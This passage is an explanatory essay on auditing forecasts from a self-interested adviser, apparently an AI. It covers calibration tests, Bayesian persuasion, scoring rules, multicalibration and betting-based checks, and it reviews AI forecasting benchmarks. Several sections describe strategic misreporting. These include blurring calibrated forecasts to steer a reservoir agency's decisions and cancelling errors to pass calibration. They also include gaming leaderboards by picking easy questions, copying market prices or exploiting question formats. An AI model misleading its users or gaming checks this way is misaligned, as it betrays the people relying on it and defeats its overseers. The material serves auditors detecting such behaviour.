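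To keep passing with 60 and 40 per cent, the adviser has to mix the days in the right proportions. Over 1,200 days, about 600 will follow a wet day and 600 a dry one, and the adviser can divide them like this:

| True chance of rain | Adviser says 60% | Adviser says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (600 days) | 400 days, 320 wet | 200 days, 160 wet |
| 20% (600 days) | 200 days, 40 wet | 400 days, 80 wet |
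| All days | 600 days, 360 wet (60%) | 600 days, 240 wet (40%) |

Mathematicians call the new set of forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. The adviser pools cases with different true chances and announces their average, as with the hundred dams that were all given 3 per cent. The individual forecasts move towards the overall average, which stays at 50 per cent.

Calibration permits no other distortion in the long run. The frequency of rain on the days given a certain forecast approaches the average true chance on those days, and a calibrated forecast must match that frequency. The forecast must therefore be an average of true chances, and no average of 20s and 80s can equal 0 or 100. Conversely, an adviser that pools days in any way it likes and announces the averages will pass, even if it pools all the days and always says 50 per cent. Jain and Perchet prove this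 for stationary and ergodic processes, which roughly means that the pattern of the weather doesn't drift and that one long record is enough to reveal it.

An auditor who sees a calibrated record of 60% and 40% forecasts learns only the minimum the adviser could know. The adviser may know nothing more, or it may know each day's weather for certain.

Blurring is worse for the user than some errors that the test catches. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which half the forecasts are 40 per cent and half are 60 per cent, but the event happens 20 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. Those forecasts are miscalibrated, but a user who has seen the record can read 40 as 20 and 60 as 80 and lose nothing. The blurred forecasts in the table can't be corrected this way, because the user can't tell which of the 60s were really 80s.

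### How blurring changes a decision

Suppose the agency can release water from the reservoir before heavy rain, at a cost of $60,000. If heavy rain falls on a full reservoir, the damage costs $100,000. The agency should therefore release water when the chance of heavy rain is at least 60 per cent. The adviser's developer owns turbines downstream and profits from every release.

With the same weather as before, an honest adviser would lead the agency to release water on 600 of the 1,200 days. The releases would cost $36 million and rain on the other days would cost $12 million, for a total of $48 million. The interested adviser instead gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on all 600 of the riskier days and on 300 of the safer ones, and a 20 per cent chance on the remaining 300. It rains on 540 of the 900 days given 60 per cent, so the forecasts are calibrated. The agency now spends $54 million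 releasing water on 900 days, and rain on the other days costs $6 million, for a total of $60 million.

The total of $60 million is exactly what the agency would have lost without an adviser. Knowing only the base rate of 50 per cent, it would never have released water, and 600 wet days would have cost $100,000 each. The adviser has a perfect record and real knowledge, but the agency gets no benefit from either. (At exactly 60 per cent the agency is indifferent, and the example follows Jain and Perchet in assuming that it then does what the adviser prefers. Saying 61 per cent would work almost as well.)

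Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In the standard model, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing its messages, and the receiver interprets each message knowing that rule. This commitment is hard to enforce in practice. Jain and Perchet's main theorem shows that a calibration test can replace it. The adviser's best long-run average payoff under the test equals its best payoff in the persuasion model. Occasionally failing the test could raise the adviser's payoff further by changing the mix of weather on the days when it passes, but the gain is at most proportional to how often it fails, so a large enough penalty for failing cancels it.

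The agency won't discover the problem by reviewing its own decisions. On the days given 60 per cent, releasing water cost as much on average as doing nothing would have. On the days given 20 per cent, doing nothing was cheaper. Jain and Perchet prove that, in general, if a user acts on calibrated forecasts, no other fixed action would have done better in the long run on the days that received a given forecast.

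An uninformed adviser can also pass the test, but it gains less. In this kind of weather, Jain and Perchet's result guarantees it only about what it would gain by always stating the base rate. In the reservoir example it would gain nothing that way, because the agency never releases water when the forecast is 50 per cent.

The adviser can benefit from blurring its forecasts even if it doesn't favour a particular action. Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that knows the market has either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of being in a good state. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vaguer ones keep users on the site looking for more information. For some weightings of these two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to announce 15 and 85 per cent. It would prefer to announce 0 and 100 per cent, but those forecasts would fail the calibration test.

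A user who drops the calibration test and learns from experience instead may end up worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a user who remembers which action has done best after each message. In one example, the adviser uses two messages honestly for half the game and then swaps their meanings. The user's running totals still reflect the old meanings, so the user adapts too slowly, and the adviser's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5. If the messages were probabilities, a calibration test would detect this swap, because it would start to rain on the days given a low chance of rain.

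### Penalties and tolerances

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a penalty that grows with the gap between a forecast and the truth. Their example is the property website Redfin, which labelled a house a "hot home" if it had at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that only 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer in that time. A simple calibration check would expose an exaggeration of that size.

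A harsher penalty will stop the website from exaggerating, but the auditor shouldn't expect it to bring out more information. A website that states probabilities can pool strong and weak houses and truthfully announce the average. In models where the sender must instead say outright which outcome will occur, a large enough penalty does force it to reveal everything it knows, because it can avoid lying only by telling the whole truth. Guo and Shmaya show that when the penalty is high, the sender gets the same payoff as if it could commit to a rule in advance, just as in Jain and Perchet's game. When the penalty is low, customers who are told to buy do so only some of the time, and the sender has to make more extreme claims to be believed. The sender's best equilibrium payoff never falls as the penalty rises, because the penalty makes its claims more credible.

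Real tests also allow some tolerance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested adviser should use it. When the adviser's payoff depends only on the forecast and the user's response, the best plan is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately. In the reservoir example, a tolerance of one percentage point on average would let the adviser say 60 per cent on 930 days instead of 900. Feng and Tang also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best plan, so limits on the adviser's computing power give the auditor little protection. They note that ordinary neural networks are often overconfident at both ends in the same way, so an auditor who finds this pattern cannot conclude from it that the adviser is manipulating anyone.

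### Misreporting for a better calibration score

An adviser with no stake in the decision may still misreport if it wants the best possible calibration score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example made of three-day blocks. The chance of rain is 50 per cent on the first day of each block, 0 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third, and an honest adviser reports exactly these probabilities. Over 1,000 blocks, the expected number of wet first days is 500, but the actual number will typically differ by about a dozen by chance, which worsens the honest adviser's score.

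A dishonest adviser can cancel each error as it arises. On the first day of each block, it puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. If it rains, the adviser says 50 per cent again on the second day, which it knows will be dry. If it doesn't rain, it says 50 per cent again on the third day, which it knows will be wet. Each block then adds one wet day and one dry day to the 50 per cent group, so the record is perfectly calibrated even though the adviser gave a false forecast in every block.

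Haghtalab and colleagues call the difference between an honest adviser's penalty and the lowest achievable one a truthfulness gap. In this example, the lowest total penalty over *T* days is zero, while the honest adviser's penalty grows with the square root of *T* under most common measures. They also prove that there is a gap under one common measure, smooth calibration error, whenever outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest adviser's penalty then grows with the square root of *T*, and some other strategy does far better.

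For the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute differences between forecasts and frequencies, the gap can be as large as a fixed share of *T*. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example in which the true probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds and never repeat. An honest adviser uses each figure only once, so the frequency for that figure is either 0 or 100 per cent, and every difference is at least one third. An adviser that always says 50 per cent has a difference close to zero. Sorting forecasts into ranges doesn't remove the incentive. The paper shows that under earlier measures, replacing all the forecasts with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. The usual measures therefore reward blurring even when nobody gains from the decision.

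Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the adviser's incentive to cancel out past errors with later forecasts. They score a random half of the days and average that score over all the ways of choosing the half. The adviser can no longer cancel an error reliably, because the chosen days may include the error but not the correction, or the reverse. Honest forecasts then score within a constant factor of the best possible result.

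Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive entirely when the adviser submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. Their measure picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below it and those above it. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by *T*² and averages over all thresholds. The standard squared measure also divides each group's square by the number of forecasts in the group, which lets the adviser improve its score by changing the sizes of the groups. Without that division, the expected score is

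(score if each outcome *y* were replaced by its true probability *p*) + Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*².

The second term doesn't depend on the forecasts, and the first is zero when the adviser reports the truth, so no other report can do better.

This gives an adviser that cares only about its score no reason to lie, but it barely deters one with a stake in the outcome. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 sites at random from a population in which half have an 80 per cent chance of flooding and half a 20 per cent chance. Truthful forecasts have an expected score of 0.00016, compared with 0.00025 for forecasting 50 per cent at every site. The difference shrinks as the number of sites grows, because any good calibration measure must approach zero for calibrated forecasts, and the 50 per cent forecasts are also calibrated.

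When the adviser sees each outcome before making its next forecast, no measure can completely remove the incentive to misreport. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that a perfectly truthful measure cannot also be complete and sound, meaning that over a long record it gives calibrated forecasts a low error and miscalibrated ones a high error. In their example, rain has a 50 per cent chance on each of the first half of the days and is certain on the second half. Occasionally the whole first half turns out dry, and an honest adviser looks badly miscalibrated because rain never followed its 50 per cent forecasts. If it keeps saying 50 per cent on the wet days, its record looks perfect, so a measure that ignores the order of the days must give the false forecasts a lower error. They use a longer argument for measures that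 take the order into account.

With ten uncertain days, this happens only once in 1,024 times, so the incentive to lie can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the ratio of an honest adviser's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches one almost exponentially fast as the record grows. However, an auditor may also want a low error to guarantee that no user, whatever they stand to gain or lose, would have done better by relying on the base rate. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that a complete measure with this guarantee can be far from truthful, because a tiny change in a forecast can change a user's action. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities include a little random noise.

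### Checking within named groups

To detect blurring, the auditor needs information that separates the days the adviser has pooled. In the rain example, the previous day's weather is enough. Of the 600 days given a 60 per cent chance of rain, 400 followed a wet day, and it rained on 320 of those 400, or 80 per cent. The forecasts are calibrated overall but not on the days that followed rain.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a general requirement called multicalibration. The auditor names a collection of groups, and the forecasts must be approximately calibrated within each one. The groups can overlap, but they can't be too small, and the auditor must be able to tell from the available data who belongs to which. The paper's motivating example is a lender that estimates the same low chance of repayment for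 everyone in a poor community. The figure may be right on average, but it is too low for the applicants who would repay. If the auditor can describe those applicants by a rule and includes them as a group, the lender's estimates for them must roughly match their higher repayment rate.

The auditor should choose the groups without looking at the outcomes, because in any record someone can find a set of people who did better than predicted by luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require multicalibration, which means calibration on every group that a chosen type of rule can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows quickly as the groups get smaller or the tolerance tighter. Computation can be the harder limit, because producing multicalibrated forecasts is as hard as weak agnostic learning,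 in which a program must do slightly better than guessing whenever some rule of the chosen type predicts noisy data well.

The auditor can use any violation it finds to improve the forecasts. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days that follow a wet day, the agency can replace the adviser's figure with 80 per cent on those days. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such corrections can make any set of forecasts multicalibrated without increasing their average squared distance from the true probabilities.

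Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that tries to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and they call its standard outcome indistinguishability. Under this standard, the auditor names tests instead of groups, and each test must accept real and simulated outcomes about equally often. For example, a test could accept any wet day that follows another wet day. In the real record of 1,200 days, this happens on 480 days, or 40 per cent. In weather simulated from the blurred forecasts, it happens on about 320 days, or 27 per cent, so the test detects the blurring.

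Dwork and colleagues show that this requirement is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related collection of groups when the tests can also see the forecasts. They also prove that questioning the adviser makes stronger tests possible. In the proof, the auditor checks the answer to a hard problem by asking the adviser for answers to slightly easier ones, and checks those the same way until it reaches problems it can solve itself. Passing even these stronger tests doesn't mean that the forecasts are close to the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues point out that a forecaster can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will detect.

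### Checking the user's own decisions

An auditor may care about only a few decisions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. The auditor names the possible actions and the losses that could follow from them. For every rule that picks the best actions under one of those losses, the average loss computed from the forecasts must equal the average actual loss. The user then knows in advance the average loss from acting on the forecasts, and can't reduce it by choosing actions as if one of the other named losses applied.

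Decision calibration is useful when there are many possible outcomes. A full calibration check has to consider every combination of probabilities the adviser might state, so the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that if the number of actions is limited, the data needed for decision calibration grow only polynomially. They tested their method on images of skin lesions, for which a clinic has many possible diagnoses but few treatments.

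The blurred reservoir forecasts pass this check. They correctly imply a cost of $54 million for releases and $6 million for rain. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee concerns averages, not individual decisions, and covers only users who rely on the forecast alone. The agency would budget accurately but still release water on 300 days when it shouldn't.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, show that an adviser can exploit this without fully knowing the true probabilities. They give an algorithm that learns from past data which approximately decision-calibrated forecasts will benefit the adviser most. With a single user, the adviser does about as well as one that knows the whole distribution and chooses from the same set of forecasts. Users have almost no reason to regret following the advice, given what it tells them. Tang and colleagues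 also note that always stating the base rate passes the check, so decision calibration doesn't require the adviser to reveal anything.

The agency can make the check stricter by comparing the adviser's recommendations with those of its own decision rule. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes a condition called decision cross-calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average for each combination of the action they imply and the action a benchmark rule implies. Suppose the agency's rule is to release water only after a wet day. The adviser recommends a release on 300 days when the rule does not, and claims a 60 per cent chance of rain on each. It rains on 60 of those days, or 20 per cent, so the adviser fails the check.

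The agency's rule works because yesterday's weather is all the adviser knows. If the adviser relied on private sensors inside the dam, it could pool high and low readings by giving both the same probability, and groups, tests or benchmarks based on the agency's own data might not separate them. The agency could require the adviser to hand over the readings after each forecast resolves, then use them to define groups for a later audit. That would expose the pooling only if the readings were complete and genuine.

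## Scoring forecasts as they resolve

An adviser that blurs its rain forecasts can pass a calibration test indefinitely, but its forecasts become less accurate. A scoring rule measures this loss of accuracy as the events resolve.

### Why honest reports score best

The Brier score is proper because an adviser that believes *p* and reports *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to its expected score, and this penalty is zero only when *q* = *p*.

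The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are again better. Reporting *q* instead of *p* adds *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) to the expected score. This is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the logarithmic score is proper too.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on rare events. If the adviser believes the probability is 3 per cent but reports 0.2 per cent, its expected Brier score barely changes, but its expected logarithmic score gets worse by 40 per cent, from 0.135 to 0.188. The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly zero for something that then happens, and no number of good forecasts can offset that.

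Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. One is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds discuss in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. An adviser that believes the probability is 3 per cent would expect a distance of 0.058 if it reported 3 per cent, but only 0.03 if it reported zero. They also introduce the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score, subtracts it from one and multiplies by 100. Perfect foresight scores 100 and constant forecasts of 50 per cent score 50. They call the index strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the plain distance. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error, which does not change its rankings because the index and the Brier score put forecasters in the same order.

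### The parts of a Brier score

Meteorologists split the Brier score of a finished record into three parts. In the notation of the calibration score, with *b* for the overall frequency of the event,

Brier score = Σ (*ρ*(*p*) − *p*)² × *n*(*p*)/*t* − Σ (*ρ*(*p*) − *b*)² × *n*(*p*)/*t* + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is the calibration score. The second is the adviser's resolving power, which is large when the event is much more frequent in some groups than in others. The last part is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which no forecast can reduce.

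In the rain example, where the true chance is 80 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one, the uncertainty is 0.25. Four advisers would expect these scores over a long record:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolving power | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Blurred (60% and 40%) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
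| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Exaggerated (100% and 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | infinite |

Unlike a calibration test, the Brier score ranks the exaggerated forecasts above the blurred ones, which suits a user who can treat a forecast of 100% as 80%. The logarithmic score ranks the exaggerated forecasts last.

### What to compare a score with

An auditor cannot tell from a Brier score of 0.24 whether 0.16 was attainable, because the weather might have been too hard to predict that well.

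*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing the adviser's actual Brier score with the score its own forecasts imply, which is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) across its forecasts *q*. This accounts for the difficulty of the questions as the adviser judges it. The exaggerating adviser's forecasts imply a score of zero but it gets 0.20, which reveals its overconfidence. The blurring adviser's forecasts imply 0.24 and it gets 0.24, while an adviser that always says 50 per cent has an implied score of 0.25 and gets 0.25 whatever happens. The comparison therefore can't reveal knowledge that the adviser lacks or withholds.

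To judge the adviser's score, the auditor needs someone else's forecasts of the same events. A simple rule may be enough. Anyone who says 80 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one will score 0.16, and the adviser will then have to explain why it did worse, at 0.24. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly argues that AI forecasters' scores gain an absolute meaning only when the comparison includes groups whose ability people already understand, such as the general public or intelligence analysts.

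### How many questions it takes

Luck affects scores as well as skill. To compare two advisers, the auditor takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages it. If these differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of questions needed to detect an average difference of *d* is about

(2.8 × *s*/*d*)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a difference of 0.01, the auditor needs (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 1,760, questions. Halving the difference would quadruple that number. In the rain example, the truthful and blurred forecasts differ by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so about 67 days would be enough.

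This assumes that both advisers answer the same questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in scores. Subtracting one adviser's score from the other's on each question removes that variation. Two advisers with separate sets of questions would each need roughly two and a half times as many questions for an equally precise comparison.

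The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If one storm decides fifty forecasts, together they provide little more evidence than one. The forecasting website Metaculus allows for this by giving some questions in its tournaments lower weights.

Published comparisons are often much smaller. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own forecasters with a prediction market on 16 elections. The forecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so one race could move each score by more than the original gap of 0.015. Confirming a gap of that size would take nearly 800 independent races if the standard deviation were again 0.15. The 16 races were also not independent. The forecasters gained on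 the market in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan by being more confident in Democrats, and one national swing may explain all three gains.

Comparing Brier scores is especially slow when probabilities are small. Suppose many similar events each have a 3 per cent chance, and one adviser says 1 per cent while another says 3. Their expected scores differ by only 0.0004 per question, and the auditor would need about 2,300 questions to detect the difference. If the auditor only wants to know whether 1 per cent is tenable, they can find out sooner with a bet.

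### Betting against the adviser

An adviser that believes its own estimates should regard bets at the odds they imply as fair, and the auditor can place such bets with imaginary money. If the adviser gives an event a 1 per cent probability, a dollar on the event pays 100 dollars if it happens, and a dollar against it pays about 1.01 dollars if it doesn't. A bettor who thinks the probability is 3 per cent puts 3 per cent of their money on the event and 97 per cent against it.

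Suppose a bettor puts money on a series of events, each of which the adviser gives a 1 per cent chance. The bettor's money triples when an event happens, and the bettor keeps about 98 per cent of it when the event doesn't. If the adviser is right, the bettor can't expect to gain, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 is about 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. So an auditor who rejects the adviser's figures once the stake has grown twentyfold will reject correct figures at most 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the bettor's current money divided by the starting stake an e-value.

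If the true chance is 3 per cent, the logarithm of the bettor's money grows on average by

0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

a question. At that rate it takes about 230 resolved questions to multiply the stake by 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. Seven events in 230 questions, about what a 3 per cent chance would produce, would turn one dollar into 23. Two events, about what the adviser predicted, would leave the bettor with less than ten cents.

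The auditor can check the running total after every question and stop at any time, which is useful for an agency that receives forecasts every week and will check the record often. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way. Someone who applies a 5 per cent test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time.

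The bettor needs a rival figure. An auditor who suspects that 1 per cent is too low, but does not know by how much, can divide the stake equally among bettors that use 2, 3, 5 and 10 per cent. The bettor at 3 per cent has to multiply its quarter by 80 to bring the total to 20 times the original stake on its own. This takes about 330 questions. The bettors can also use any information available before the outcome. Against the blurred rain forecasts, a bettor that uses the previous day's weather would multiply its stake by 20 in about 17 days.

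Such a bet is a running comparison of logarithmic scores, because the logarithm of the bettor's money always equals the adviser's total score minus the bettor's. The adviser must not see the bettor's figure before giving its own, because it could copy that figure and the bettor's money would never grow. If the bettor loses money, that shows only that its figures were no better than the adviser's.

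Dams fail too rarely for 230 questions to be enough. Suppose the adviser gave each of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 structures a 0.01 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the bettor gave each 0.15 per cent. Each failure would multiply the bettor's money by 15, and each year without a failure would reduce it by about 40 per cent. Two failures in the first four years would justify rejecting the adviser's figures, unless one flood caused both.

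### How AI forecasters score

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal test of a forecaster is to ask about future events and score the answers as the events resolve, which can take months or longer. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from data series (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen a year later), and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030).

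Newer systems face different questions from older ones, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For a data question, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question's difficulty, and estimates all these numbers together. Subtracting the difficulty from a forecaster's score reduces both the credit for success on easy questions and the penalty for failure on hard ones.

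In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 by this method, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. If the leading AI entry, a system from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was around 15 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it, since a comparison with too few questions would also fail to find a difference.

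The comparison relies on little human data. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous recalculation of the results, that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and these count as much in the overall score as 521 data questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects that the humans worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas its own teams do better by discussing and revising theirs. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old baseline.

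The published figures can also mislead because they shift with the difficulty of the questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus explains that the institute adds the average difficulty of all the questions back in before calculating the index, and that the newer questions were harder.

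The most serious objection is that forecasters on the main leaderboard can copy the market price, which they see as it stood ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus therefore compared 527 entries with the prices their forecasters had seen. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The institute's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that anyone can get by always saying 50 per cent. With the price they reached 68.1, but copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9.

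The superforecasters, who also saw the price, and Cassi's system came closest to beating the price. Each did significantly better than the price in a test without the correction. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard, so its result still needs some discount for luck.

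Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Such copying matters to an auditor because the adviser may have nothing to copy on other important questions. For example, there is no market price for the failure of a particular dam.

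Some researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by running backtests, in which they ask an AI about past events and try to hide everything published after the forecast date. Later information can still leak in through the model's training data or through web pages updated since then. Murphy used four layers of protection, including a second AI model that screened search results, but a later audit still flagged 1.5 per cent of the results that got through. If an agent reads twenty results per question and the leaks are spread at random, it will see at least one leak on about a quarter of its questions, though not every leak gives away the answer. In Murphy's backtest of four AI agents, only Murphy's own was significantly better overall than a baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies without AI, and none was significantly better on the market questions alone.

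Metaculus runs a live comparison between AI systems and ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides so that the AI systems can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the AI team's probability divided by the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, which means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,700 questions.

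*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller lead for the professionals, 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In a separate Metaculus competition that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with one of the companies involved. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the open problem is how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions.

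### Gaming the score

An adviser that optimises only its score can improve it without forecasting better. The simplest way is to choose easy questions. If it answers only questions where the chance is 1 per cent, and forecasts 1 per cent each time, it will average about 0.01, far better than the superforecasters' 0.081. ForecastBench prevents this by requiring answers to 95 per cent of the questions and scoring each unanswered one as a forecast of 50 per cent. Because the Brier score is proper, skipping a question can then never give the adviser a better expected score than answering with its actual estimate.

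Adjusting for difficulty reduces the advantage of choosing easy questions but may create an advantage in choosing hard ones. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was close to 50 per cent, and worst where the market was nearly certain. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. The superforecasters' own mix of questions did not help them, but an adviser free to choose its questions could seek out those on which the market was undecided. An agency should therefore choose the questions itself, or draw them at random from a list it fixed in advance.

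Forecasters can also raise their scores by exploiting a question's format. Metaculus asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month but accepted forecasts over a continuous range. Some developers had their systems put all the probability on whole numbers. This "porcupine" of spikes raised their scores without reflecting any better knowledge of Airbus's deliveries. Metaculus now converts such questions so that only whole numbers are possible.

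A contest that rewards only the winner gives even a well-informed adviser a reason to misreport. Suppose ten advisers all know that each of 100 independent events has a 30 per cent chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all of them say 30 per cent, they tie, and a draw gives each a one in ten chance of the prize. If one of them says 29 per cent every time instead, its expected score worsens by only 0.0001, but it wins outright whenever 29 or fewer events happen, which has a probability of about 46 per cent. The others have the same incentive to misreport. An adviser that knows less than its rivals has a reason to take bigger risks, since an honest report would almost never win.

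A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest. With ten advisers, the auditor gives each a chance of winning equal to one tenth of

1 + (average Brier score of the other nine) − (own Brier score).

The ten advisers' chances of winning add up to one, and each adviser maximises its own chance by minimising its expected Brier score, which it does by reporting the probabilities it believes. The drawback is that greater skill raises an adviser's chance only slightly. If one adviser has a Brier score of 0.16 and the other nine have 0.24, the best has a 10.8 per cent chance of winning and each of the others has 9.9 per cent.

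When a developer advertises first place on a leaderboard, the result may partly reflect luck, especially if the developer entered many versions of the same system. Suppose twenty versions are equally good, and the difference between any two versions' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After 500 questions, the luckiest version's mean score will typically be about 0.009 better than the average of all twenty. An auditor can remove this advantage by testing the winner again on new questions. Metaculus does this when it compares AI systems with professional forecasters. It selects the ten best systems on one set of questions and scores them against the professionals on another.

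## When the adviser gains from the decision or can affect the outcome

A proper score makes honest reporting the adviser's best strategy only if the adviser cares only about its score and its report does not change the event. John McCarthy stated the second condition in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes the passage. An adviser to a government agency may violate both conditions.

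### Outweighing an outside gain

In the reservoir example, a release costs the agency $60,000 and heavy rain on a full reservoir costs $100,000, so the agency releases water when the forecast is 60 per cent or more. Suppose the adviser's developer owns the turbines downstream and earns $5,000 from each release. If the adviser believes the chance of heavy rain is 55 per cent but reports 60, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.05², or 0.0025. The agency then releases water at an expected cost $5,000 higher than if it had not, and the developer earns $5,000.

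The agency could fine the developer in proportion to the Brier score. To outweigh the gain, the fine must be at least 5,000/0.0025, or $2 million per point. An honest forecast of 55 per cent would then cost the developer $405,000 if heavy rain falls and $605,000 if it doesn't. A fixed fee could cover the average fine, but the developer's net payment would still vary by $200,000 depending on the weather, while the expected loss the fine prevents for the agency is $5,000.

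Even this fine doesn't deter every lie. If the adviser believes the probability is 59 per cent, reporting 60 worsens its score by only 0.0001, so deterring that lie would take a fine of $50 million a point. No finite fine can deter every lie when the adviser's belief is just below the threshold, but these lies also do the least harm. At 59 per cent, an unnecessary release costs the agency $1,000 on average.

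Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose the developer gains $1 million if the agency leaves a dam alone, and the adviser believes the dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing but could report just under 0.2 per cent. To offset the gain from the lower report, a fine based on the Brier rule would have to be about $1.3 billion times the Brier score. A developer whose adviser honestly reported 3 per cent would then owe $1.2 billion if the dam failed. Under the logarithmic rule, that bill would be about $65 million. The agency would still have to collect it up to twenty years later.

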